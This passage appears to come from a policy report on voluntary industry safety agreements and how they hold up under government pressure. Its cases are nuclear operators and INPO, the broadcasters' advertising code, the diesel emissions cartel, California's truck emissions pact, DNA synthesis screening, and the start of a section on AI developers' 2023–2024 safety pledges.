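
INPO had more influence once the plant was shut, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. In August 1987 Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan that one senior NRC official thought blamed the operators for everything. INPO told a committee of the company's board that management's approach had not changed and that any improvement was unlikely to last. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that in September the NRC's chairman rebuked the executives and said the plant would not reopen soon. INPO inspected the plant again and returned its rating to 5. In January 1988 Pate asked the company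 to send his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

Several top executives lost their jobs. In its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the NRC also faulted corporate management, as INPO had done for years. It let the plant reopen in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. The main penalty was therefore the closure, which only the NRC had ordered. INPO contributed a diagnosis that the board could not easily dismiss as a bureaucrat's opinion, because it came from fellow operators.

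### Safety before and after

David and colleagues measured how often plants had to shut down unexpectedly, usually because equipment failed or an operator made a mistake. More than 70% of these outages began with a "scram", the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment, which makes a serious accident more likely.

They followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991. In their model, a plant's risk of an unplanned outage at any moment has three parts:

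risk = common curve × plant factor × maintenance adjustment

The common curve shows how risk changes with time since a plant restarted. The adjustment accounts for the timing of refuelling and the length of the previous outage. Each plant has a separate factor for each of three periods, and a fall in that factor from one period to the next means the plant has become more reliable.

| Period | Average risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 100) | Average time between outages |
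|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 100 | 26 days |
| 1980–85 | 80 | 33 days |
| 1986–91 | 51 | 53 days |

The risk roughly halved, mostly after 1985. Better training is a plausible cause. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, and both INPO and the NRC had pressed for better training. Experience alone is a less likely explanation, because earlier studies had found that nuclear plants improve much more slowly after their first decade, while these plants improved faster as they entered their second.

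The largest declines were at the plants with the worst early records, where INPO and the NRC would have concentrated their efforts. But this pattern is partly statistical, since a decline is harder to detect at a plant that had few outages to begin with. At Point Beach 1, one of the most reliable plants, the risk fell by more than half, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Peach Bottom's two reactors showed no significant improvement and had the third- and fourth-highest risks in the sample after 1985.

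The study can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because every nuclear utility belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC. Researchers studying Responsible Care, by contrast, could compare its members with chemical companies outside it. In the late 1980s, when reliability was improving fastest, the NRC also began closing unsafe plants for years at a time. INPO and the NRC together probably produced the improvement, and nobody has shown that INPO would have achieved much alone.

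A plant's risk depended heavily on who ran it. David and colleagues found no significant difference in risk within ten of the eleven groups of reactors that shared a site and an operator, while similar reactors run by different utilities often differed widely. This supports INPO's view that the trouble at Peach Bottom started in head office.

Unplanned outages are an imperfect measure of safety, though. Before the accident, the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest risk of all 47, but it had the same valve flaw that contributed to the other reactor's meltdown.

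### When plants began to compete

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors and at those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety had improved after the transfers. The estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in this research and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in data from before 2008. The improvement is doubtful, but neither study found that the new owners made plants less safe.

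Hausman thinks the new owners took care because a running plant was very profitable and a forced shutdown was expensive. She adds that this incentive depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. The economists Wolak and Taylor warn that restructuring created new conflicts between public safety and firms' finances.

These studies measured safety, not how openly companies shared information. But in 2010, about a decade after most of the sales, the chief executives still met to hear one another's grades, and no utility had left INPO. Competition may have strained their cooperation less than expected because nuclear plants had much lower running costs than the coal and gas plants they competed with. An owner had little to gain from withholding a safety improvement from another nuclear company.

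### Secrecy, dependence and unusual conditions

INPO promises confidentiality so that workers will speak frankly, but this keeps the public uninformed. People living near Peach Bottom could not look up its grade while it was operating with a 5. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them, according to ELR's summary of *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The reasoning in an earlier ruling in the case, as the Department of Justice recounts, was that disclosure would make such reports harder for the NRC to obtain. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the reports means the public has to trust the NRC to act on what INPO tells it.

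The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. Another worry is that self-regulation makes the regulator lax. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If self-regulation does have this effect, INPO could weaken the NRC, on which its own authority depends.

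Few industries could reproduce the conditions INPO worked under. It dealt with 26 companies that ran a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites. When it began, most utilities were regional monopolies whose regulated prices let them recover their costs, so a careless utility could not take customers from a careful one. Every operator also needed a federal licence, so any company that held out was still within the regulator's reach.

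Offshore drilling has more varied companies and technologies than nuclear power, and its firms may not want competitors inspecting their equipment. The oil spill commission still recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, because drillers, like nuclear operators, depend on federal permission to operate. It noted that oil executives would first need assurance that cooperating on safety would not become evidence of an antitrust violation.

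## Broadcasters and truck makers whose agreements United States authorities opposed

The oil executives' worry about antitrust law had a precedent in American television. In 1979 the Justice Department sued the National Association of Broadcasters over its code of conduct, which limited commercials, and within four years the code was gone. In 2025 the federal government told truck makers to abandon a promise they had made to California to meet emissions standards. Neither agreement was about safety in the ordinary sense, and the truck makers' agreement included a state government as a party. But both offer some evidence of what firms do once a government opposes an agreement they have already signed.

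### How the television code worked

The association adopted its Television Code in 1952, when members of Congress worried that crime shows encouraged juvenile delinquency. The Code covered programmes and advertising, and any station could subscribe. According to Judge Harold Greene's opinion in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed in 1978, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing.

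The Code allowed network affiliates to show 9.5 minutes of commercials an hour in prime time and 16 minutes at other times. It also limited the number of breaks and consecutive announcements, and barred stations from advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. The final limits for children's programmes were 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 9.5 at weekends, counting promotions as well as commercials, according to Wicks (1989) in *The Effect of Market Structure, Profitability and Organization Size on Commercialization, Clutter*.

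The association spent about $770,000 a year on enforcement. Its staff checked samples of stations' programme logs, and a station that persistently broke the rules could lose the right to display a Seal of Good Practice. Few viewers probably chose a channel for its seal, but some advertisers preferred stations that subscribed to the Code. One Code official testified that a station "would rather not be known as someone bucking" the system. The association admitted that many stations outside the Code followed it.

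Stations had another reason to follow the Code, because they needed licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In the 1960s the FCC considered setting its own limits on commercials but gave up when Congress and the industry objected. From 1973, its staff referred any licence application that proposed more than 16 minutes of commercials an hour to the full Commission. In 1974 the FCC said the Code's limits for children's programmes were comparable to those it would have considered imposing.

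Wicks cites two studies of compliance with the guidelines on commercial time. FCC staff found 99.67% of broadcast hours within the guidelines, and the association found 99.84%. But the stations in these studies averaged less than 11 minutes of commercials an hour, so a limit of 16 minutes was easy to meet. Compliance may have been worse where the limit was tight. In another study Wicks cites, New York's three network stations averaged 13.5 minutes of non-programme material an hour in prime time, when the Code allowed 9.5.

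### The antitrust case

Viewers presumably liked fewer commercials, but the Justice Department was concerned about the advertisers, who had to compete for less airtime. Suppose a network can sell 12 minutes an hour at $100,000 a minute and take in $1.2 million. If every network stops at 9.5 minutes and the shortage pushes the price up to $140,000, each takes in $1.33 million. Advertisers pay more, and shoppers may eventually pay more for the products.

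The government had some evidence that broadcasters were thinking about money. The association's manual called self-regulation "insurance" for its members' profits, and its staff had written memos about which break lengths would bring in more revenue. Association officials swore that they had only wanted to protect viewers from excessive advertising.

In March 1982 Greene ruled that the rule on multiple products was illegal, whatever its purpose. A company that wanted to promote a shampoo and a hairspray together had to buy 60 seconds even if 30 would do, and on a popular network programme the difference in price could exceed $100,000. The rule was hardest on small companies, because a large one could afford the full minute and fill it with several products.

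Greene sent the limits on minutes and breaks to trial. He thought commercial time might have been just as scarce without the Code, since an hour has only 60 minutes and the FCC already discouraged excessive advertising. The trial never took place, and no court decided whether the limits had raised prices.

The association had argued that the Code was voluntary. Greene answered that price-fixing agreements are almost always voluntary, in the sense that no court will enforce them against a reluctant member. He accepted that purely advisory standards might be treated more leniently, but the log checks and disciplinary hearings showed that this code was more than advice. Enforcement thus counted against the broadcasters, as Lenox warned it might.

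Congressional committees had praised self-regulation in broadcasting, and the FCC had counted compliance with the time limits in stations' favour when renewing licences. Greene held that this support did not exempt the broadcasters from antitrust law, because only Congress could exempt an industry, but he left open whether the FCC's approval might matter at trial.

The two sides also disagreed about what would happen without the Code. The association predicted either many more commercials or FCC regulation. The Justice Department thought that competition for viewers, including from cable and videotape, would restrain broadcasters at least as well as the Code had. Greene declined to choose between these predictions because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a society of engineers had barred its members from competitive bidding, claiming that it would lead to poor workmanship.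 The Court held that rivals cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, even to public safety. This precedent is also an obstacle for AI developers who want to agree on delays. It does not outlaw every joint precaution, because rivals may still defend an agreement by showing that it doesn't restrict competition unreasonably.

### Why the association dropped the whole code

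Greene had struck down a single advertising rule, whereas the Schechter ruling had annulled every industry code at once. The settlement that followed Greene's ruling went further but still left most of the Code in place. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the association agreed to stop enforcing all three sets of challenged rules and never to adopt new ones on the amount, length or placement of commercials. It could keep its standards on programme content and deceptive advertising. Each station could still set its own limits, and broadcasters could still lobby together for a law.

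The court entered the settlement in November 1982, and the association then gave up the rest of the Code. The settlement did not require this, although the Christian Science Monitor's *'We'll be right back, after these many words'* reported that the association dropped the Code as part of the settlement.

The association most likely dropped the rest of the Code because it feared more lawsuits. The Justice Department had reportedly threatened further action, this time on the ground that other parts of the Code violated free speech. In 1976 a federal court in California had called the Code a "joint attempt to monopolize the nation's airwaves", although a higher court reversed that judgment on other grounds. Private parties could also sue under antitrust law for three times their losses. The Code's most valuable rules were already gone, so the association had little reason to keep running that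 risk to preserve the others.

The broadcasters could probably have restored the Code. In January 1983 the trade newsletter Television Digest (1983) wrote that a law letting the association reinstate it would have a good chance of passing both houses of Congress "if industry sought it". The limits on advertising never returned as an industry agreement, which suggests that many broadcasters did not mind losing them. The newsletter also described an industry that wanted fewer rules so that it could compete with cable.

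### Commercials after the code

Wicks reports that the networks had scheduled three minutes of commercials per half hour of prime time under the Code, and that several years later all three exceeded the old limit by only "a bit". The most popular network sold slightly more time than the others.

Self-interest is enough to explain why the networks behaved this way. There were only three of them, they dealt with one another every season, and each could count its rivals' commercials by watching television. In the repeated game described earlier, firms like these can sustain restraint without an agreement. Holding back also made commercial sense, because viewers remember only about four commercials at a time, so each extra one makes the rest less valuable to advertisers. Both reasons fit the Justice Department's prediction about competition, but an economist would also expect the first kind of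 restraint from a cartel that no longer needs written rules.

Other practices changed more. Broadcasters began to sell 15-second commercials once the rule on multiple products was gone. The association had also vetted national commercials before broadcast, and the networks took over most of that work. In 1987 all three networks cut their vetting departments to save money.

The restraint on commercial time did not last either. In November 1999, American television shows carried between 12.5 and 21 minutes an hour of commercials and other non-programme material. Even the lowest figure was above the Code's old prime-time limit for network stations, although the Code had allowed 16 minutes at other hours. The antitrust suit cannot be blamed for all of this. The FCC abolished its own guideline on commercial time in 1984, so within two years both the agreement and the regulator's pressure behind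 it were gone. Cable had also changed the business by 1999.

The evidence on children's programmes is more limited. An association study cited by Wicks found about 8.5 minutes of commercials an hour and about 13 minutes of non-programme material in all. The total is above the Code's limits, but the association and the FCC collected most of their data before the Code ended, so these figures do not show what happened afterwards. By 1987 the FCC was asking how many more minutes of commercials children were seeing now that its guidelines were gone.

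In 1990 Congress limited advertising in children's programmes to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and a little over 10 at weekends. These limits were close to the Code's, but somewhat looser because the Code had also counted promotions. They applied to every station, including those that had never subscribed to the Code. The association had warned that regulation would replace the Code, and for children's programmes it did, after a gap of about eight years. Congress set no such limit for programmes aimed at adults.

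### When rivals agree not to do better

Greene's case concerned prices, but an agreement between rivals can also suppress improvement. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, which removes nitrogen oxides that are harmful to breathe. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's competition chief, said the companies had the technology to cut emissions by more than the law required but avoided competing to do so.

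The companies had agreed to this at regular technical meetings, much like those where engineers might draft a safety standard. Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* dates the collusion from 2009 to 2014. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). All the companies admitted their part. The Commission had never before treated cooperation on technical development as a cartel, and it reduced the fines by 20% because the theory was new.

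A safety agreement usually sets a minimum that firms are free to exceed, but the car makers' understanding worked as a maximum. Each could spend less on cleaner engines because it knew the others would not make it look bad by offering one. A minimum can become a maximum, even if its wording stays the same, when members come to expect that nobody will exceed it. The authorities therefore have good reason to be suspicious when competitors meet to discuss how much precaution is enough, even if the published standard looks good.

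Competitors in Europe may still work together on environmental goals when the arrangement helps competition, according to the law firm Ashurst in *The car emission cleaning cartel*. The case provides little evidence of how firms behave once an authority ends an agreement, because the collusion had stopped seven years before the fine.

### The Clean Truck Partnership

In July 2023 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, announced an agreement with ten truck and engine makers and their trade association. The companies included Cummins, Daimler Truck North America, Ford, General Motors, Paccar, Volvo Group North America and Navistar, now called International. According to CARB, they committed to meet California's vehicle standards, which would require them to sell zero-emission trucks. In return, CARB would give them reasonable lead time before new requirements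 took effect.

The most unusual term was that the companies would comply "regardless of whether any other entity challenges California's authority". Federal law bars states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles, but it directs the Environmental Protection Agency to waive the ban for California unless one of three grounds for refusal applies. California had received more than 50 waivers since the 1960s, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*. The agreement was meant to keep the standards in force if a future federal government tried to take the waivers away.

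The partnership is therefore only partly comparable to the broadcasters' code. The companies negotiated it with a state government that already had standards for their trucks, rather than drafting it alone to regulate themselves, and the state later treated it as a contract. The partnership was closer to the agreements that Dutch firms signed with their government.

### Opposite orders from two governments

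In June 2025, within two years of the partnership's signing, President Trump signed resolutions, passed by Congress, that revoked the federal waivers allowing California's truck standards. California maintained that the partnership still bound the companies because they had promised to comply whether or not the waivers remained in force.

On 7 August the Justice Department sent letters telling Daimler, Volvo and International to "cease-and-desist" from complying with the Clean Truck Partnership, which it called illegal, according to Transport Topics' *Truck OEMs Score Win Over CARB in Clean Trucks Lawsuit*. Four days later those three companies and Paccar sued California, asking the court to nullify the agreement. FleetOwner's *Truck OEMs want to leave CARB's Clean Truck Partnership* (2025) reported that the companies said they were "in an impossible position".

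The Federal Trade Commission had also been investigating whether the partnership violated antitrust law. The concern was plausible because truck makers that all agree to sell fewer diesel trucks could end up charging more for them. The commission closed the investigation after the Justice Department's letters, according to *Gavin Newsom's "Clean Truck" Mandate, An Act of Utter Stupidity*, a blog post by Flanakin, an opponent of the California rules. Closing the investigation did not determine whether the agreement was lawful.

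The federal objection that reached court concerned the division of power between the state and federal governments. If California could obtain by contract what federal law prevented it from ordering, the ban on state standards would have little effect. California could answer that the companies had made the promise freely and received concessions in return.

On 27 October California sued the companies for breach of contract, which backfired by showing that the threat of enforcement was real. Four days later Judge Dena Coggins issued a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. According to the Climate Litigation Database, she barred California from enforcing the partnership or threatening to, because she found serious questions about whether federal law overrode it. Inside EPA's *Court Grants Industry Bid To Block CARB Enforcement Of Clean Truck Pact* (2025) reported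 that she refused the companies' request to block several of the state's regulations and rejected a free speech claim.

The dispute was still unresolved nearly a year later, when the Trump administration urged a federal judge on 9 October 2026 to strike down California's efforts to enforce stricter standards on truck makers (Chiem, 2026, *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules*). California had some success on a related question in September 2026, when another court temporarily stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from reclassifying four older waivers so that Congress could revoke them as it had revoked the truck waivers in 2025. That decision didn't restore the truck waivers, but it shows that the method Congress used is open to dispute.

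### What the truck makers did next

The four companies that sued had promised to meet California's standards even if someone challenged the state's authority. They went to court about two months after the challenge succeeded. By then the Justice Department had ordered three of them to stop, so nobody knows whether they would have kept to the agreement if the federal government had only withdrawn its permission. Still, they asked the court to free them from the whole agreement, which is more than they needed if they only wanted to know which government to obey.

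The order of the exchange may also have made the agreement easier to leave. The companies wanted time and concessions, which the regulator could grant early, while California wanted them to sell cleaner trucks over many years. Once a company has what it bargained for, it has less to lose by walking away, unless it expects to need the regulator's goodwill again. The truck makers do expect to need it to some degree, because the regulator certifies the vehicles and engines they sell in California. In a statement to FreightWaves, reported in *Judge blocks CARB's Clean Truck Partnership enforcement*, the regulator stressed that the injunction had not disrupted this certification programme.

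The other six companies did not join the lawsuit, but that doesn't show they kept the promise. Cummins, one of the six, delayed a new diesel engine because of regulatory uncertainty, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. A company in its position might reasonably wait to learn which rules will apply before spending more on either cleaner or dirtier engines.

The Trucker's *Court grants temporary injunction for truck manufacturers* reported that a campaign group, Idle Giants, complained after the injunction of the manufacturers' "continued failure to supply clean and affordable trucks". The word "continued" implies that the group was already dissatisfied while the agreement was in force. But a complaint from campaigners is weak evidence of a change in conduct. A proper test would compare each signatory's zero-emission truck sales in California before and after October 2025 with its sales in states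 that never adopted the standards. Even then, a fall in sales could reflect the loss of the state's legal powers as much as the loss of the agreement, since both happened within five months.

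## DNA synthesis companies and the voluntary screening of dangerous orders

Unlike truck makers, who faced conflicting demands from two governments, American DNA synthesis companies faced one government that took a long time to decide what it wanted. In May 2025 the White House ordered a revision of the federal rules on screening DNA orders, and it issued the new rules 18 months later. Many companies had promised to screen orders well before any of these rules existed, so the case can show how a voluntary promise holds up when the government backs it and that backing then becomes uncertain.

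### What the companies sell and what they check

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Most purchases come from drug companies, universities and contract research or manufacturing firms, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Some customers order whole genes, but a growing share of purchases are oligonucleotides, which are shorter. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer and make its own DNA.

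A few DNA sequences are dangerous because they come from pathogens or encode toxins. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook showed they could produce infectious poliovirus from sequence data and commercially available DNA, without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the industry responded. The company Blue Heron was already testing screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and manufacturers worried that they might accidentally help someone break the law. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, for delivery to a London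 house.

That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before something went wrong. It relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In November 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still exists.

The consortium's members promise to follow a common protocol. According to the founding announcement in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they compare the full sequence of every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and at least one international sequence database. They also check who is ordering. If a sequence causes concern, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

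*Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering-biology research group EBRC, reports that a company must show it can screen orders before joining the consortium, but the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards. The entry test gives some protection against adverse selection, which Responsible Care lacked, but it doesn't prevent a member from later cutting back on staff who review suspicious orders. Jason Gammack, who writes as a supplier, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

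### The 80% estimate and the companies outside

People often credit the consortium with 80% of the market. The figure goes back to its founders' press release, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, which said the five companies had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a think-tank report, later gave "roughly 80% of the industry" for the larger membership. Another think-tank paper, AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), states only that members have a majority of gene synthesis capacity.

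The founders' 2009 estimate, even if correct, covered the capacity to make genes, not the number of suppliers or DNA orders. In the mid-2000s most suppliers sold short pieces, and gene-length DNA was a small part of the market. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a map of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without saying so publicly. Mehta and Hopkins say that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

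Not all companies outside the consortium have refused to take part. Zakaria and colleagues think that many suppliers in poorer countries don't screen because their governments have never raised the subject. Participation can also differ among companies in the same country. China has no national screening policy, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the consortium.

Partial membership is a bigger problem here than in the pollution models. In Dawson and Segerson's example, one firm could meet the whole industry's target by cutting its own emissions further. A DNA company can't make up for a rival's missing checks by screening its own orders more carefully, because someone with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Screening by companies with 80% of capacity is therefore much less reassuring than an 80% cut in pollution would be.

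### Why careful companies can lose orders

Software can do most of the screening, but an order that resembles something dangerous needs an expert. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall told the public broadcaster KPBS (2019) that genes were getting cheaper while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. Suppose screening costs an average of $4 per order. That is 4% of the price of a $100 order, but 10% if competition cuts the price to $40.

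A legitimate customer gets the same DNA whether or not the company screens orders, and may get it sooner from one that doesn't. Gammack adds that careful suppliers sometimes have to turn away revenue. Screening mainly benefits the public, so customers have little reason to pay extra for it.

Price pressure nearly produced a weaker standard in 2009. A German-founded trade group had drafted a code under which human experts would review matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, then announced a fully automated alternative that was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics said it was worse than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it by September. Both companies helped found the consortium two months later. Criticism swayed two prominent companies that had published their plan, but it would be less likely to sway a small supplier that quietly did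 no screening.

### From guidance to a purchasing condition

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government mandate common screening standards and require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that complied. An interagency group preferred voluntary guidance, which officials could update easily and which needed no new regulator. The health department issued that guidance in 2010, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* state that "adherence is voluntary". The department broadened its advice in *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).

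Under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier could still refuse to screen, but it would lose those customers. Gronvall had argued in 2019 that such a requirement would turn screening from a burden into a business advantage.

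Suppose a supplier makes a profit of 20, spread evenly across its sales, and screening would cost it 3. If federally funded researchers account for a quarter of its sales, refusing to screen would lose it 5 in profit, so it screens. If they account for only a tenth, refusing would lose it 2, which is less than the cost of screening, so it does not screen. The condition gives a supplier with no such customers no financial reason to screen.

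The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a short statement in which the company "self-attests" to following the rules. Such statements suggest that suppliers wanted to keep federally funded customers. They are poor evidence of how well anyone screened, for the same reason that a Blue Eagle in a shop window was poor evidence of what the shop paid its workers.

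### Eighteen months of uncertainty

The framework's first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025, and a stricter second stage on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. President Trump had already withdrawn the Biden order that created it, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025, he signed an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, a deadline they missed by 15 months.

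It was hard to tell which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues describe the May order as having "countermanded" the funding requirements. The health department's web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Yet Eurofins Genomics, in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, told customers to expect stricter screening of short pieces from October 2026. On 2 October 2026, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* still treated the second stage as eleven days away. Suppliers would then have to recognise sequences by what they do as well as by their resemblance to listed ones, but officials had not published the guidance they had promised on how to do this.

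The industry remained publicly committed to screening. In February 2026, AEI still described consortium members as committed to the protocol. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. FAI, a think tank, helped organise the letter.

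Companies that already screen have a reason to want a law, since it would impose the same cost on rivals that don't. The cotton mills turned to the federal government for much the same reason. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could also entrench large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. The companies' argument may still be right, but because they have these motives, their support for a law doesn't prove that they screen carefully.

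There are no before-and-after figures for DNA synthesis like those for chemical plants. Each estimate of who screens covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether any supplier relaxed its checks after May 2025. Test orders, like the Guardian's in 2006, are a more direct check than company statements, but a single round wouldn't show a change either.

Naming the companies that fail is normally an easy way to shame them, but publishing such results here would also tell a dangerous customer where to order, a problem the chemical industry did not have. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily identify a lax supplier. Its other goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers,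 and having 90% of suppliers catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The 80% goal is far more demanding than the consortium's 80% of capacity because it is a share of companies.

Even if every company kept screening through those 18 months, that would not show they would continue if the government lost interest. The May 2025 order called for stronger enforcement and for coverage of privately funded research, so a supplier that dismantled its screening would probably have had to rebuild it. In the truck makers' case, by contrast, the federal government wanted them to stop complying.

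### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a national policy that keeps the purchasing condition but no longer relies on suppliers' own assurances. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run tests in which people pose as attackers. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised.

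The policy mainly penalizes the buyer. A researcher who violates it can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. By contrast, shoppers who ignored the Blue Eagle faced no penalty. A university has good reason to stop its laboratories from using uncertified suppliers, and certification means it no longer has to judge suppliers' claims on its own.

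The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST has enough money for the work. NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding and that a later administration could revise the policy. If tests are rare, suppliers may learn to discount them, as the Colombian villagers did with inspections.

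The policy still does not cover privately funded buyers, who account for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that serves both covered and uncovered buyers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to. A supplier that sells only to privately funded buyers still has little reason to pay for screening.

### Laws that would bind the suppliers

Only legislation would deal with those suppliers directly. The table compares the American policy with the main alternatives. The British, European and New Zealand entries are based on Mehta and Hopkins's survey, which describes the situation as of about March 2026.

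| Measure | Who has to act | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American national policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business | Loss of funding | Issued November 2026, full effect October 2027 |
| American Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis suppliers | Commerce Department rules would follow | Introduced January 2026, not passed |
| British screening guidance | Nobody, as it is voluntary | None comparable to the American funding condition | Published October 2024 |
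| Proposed EU Biotech Act | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Private as well as public bodies | Left to regulators | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

The Senate bill would also have NIST set up a place to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). In November, NTI urged Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in its next term. Legislators in California and New York have introduced their own bills. Gammack praises California for acting but would prefer one national rule to differing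 state rules.

The EU proposal comes closest to an ordinary mandate, since national authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them. American rules could still have more influence abroad, because buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a rule for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. That estimate assumes that suppliers who screen orders from American customers will screen other customers' orders too, but the November policy does not require even suppliers in the United States to do so.

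## AI developers' pledges of 2023 and 2024 and who kept them

AI developers joined their two main safety agreements just by signing, and neither agreement set a penalty for breaking it. A DNA company, by contrast, has to show that it can screen orders before it joins its industry's consortium. The first AI agreement was a set of commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023. In the second, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks. Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments.

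### What the companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight White House commitments. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), describes them as non-binding. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

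The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments, which were broader, were to research harms to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

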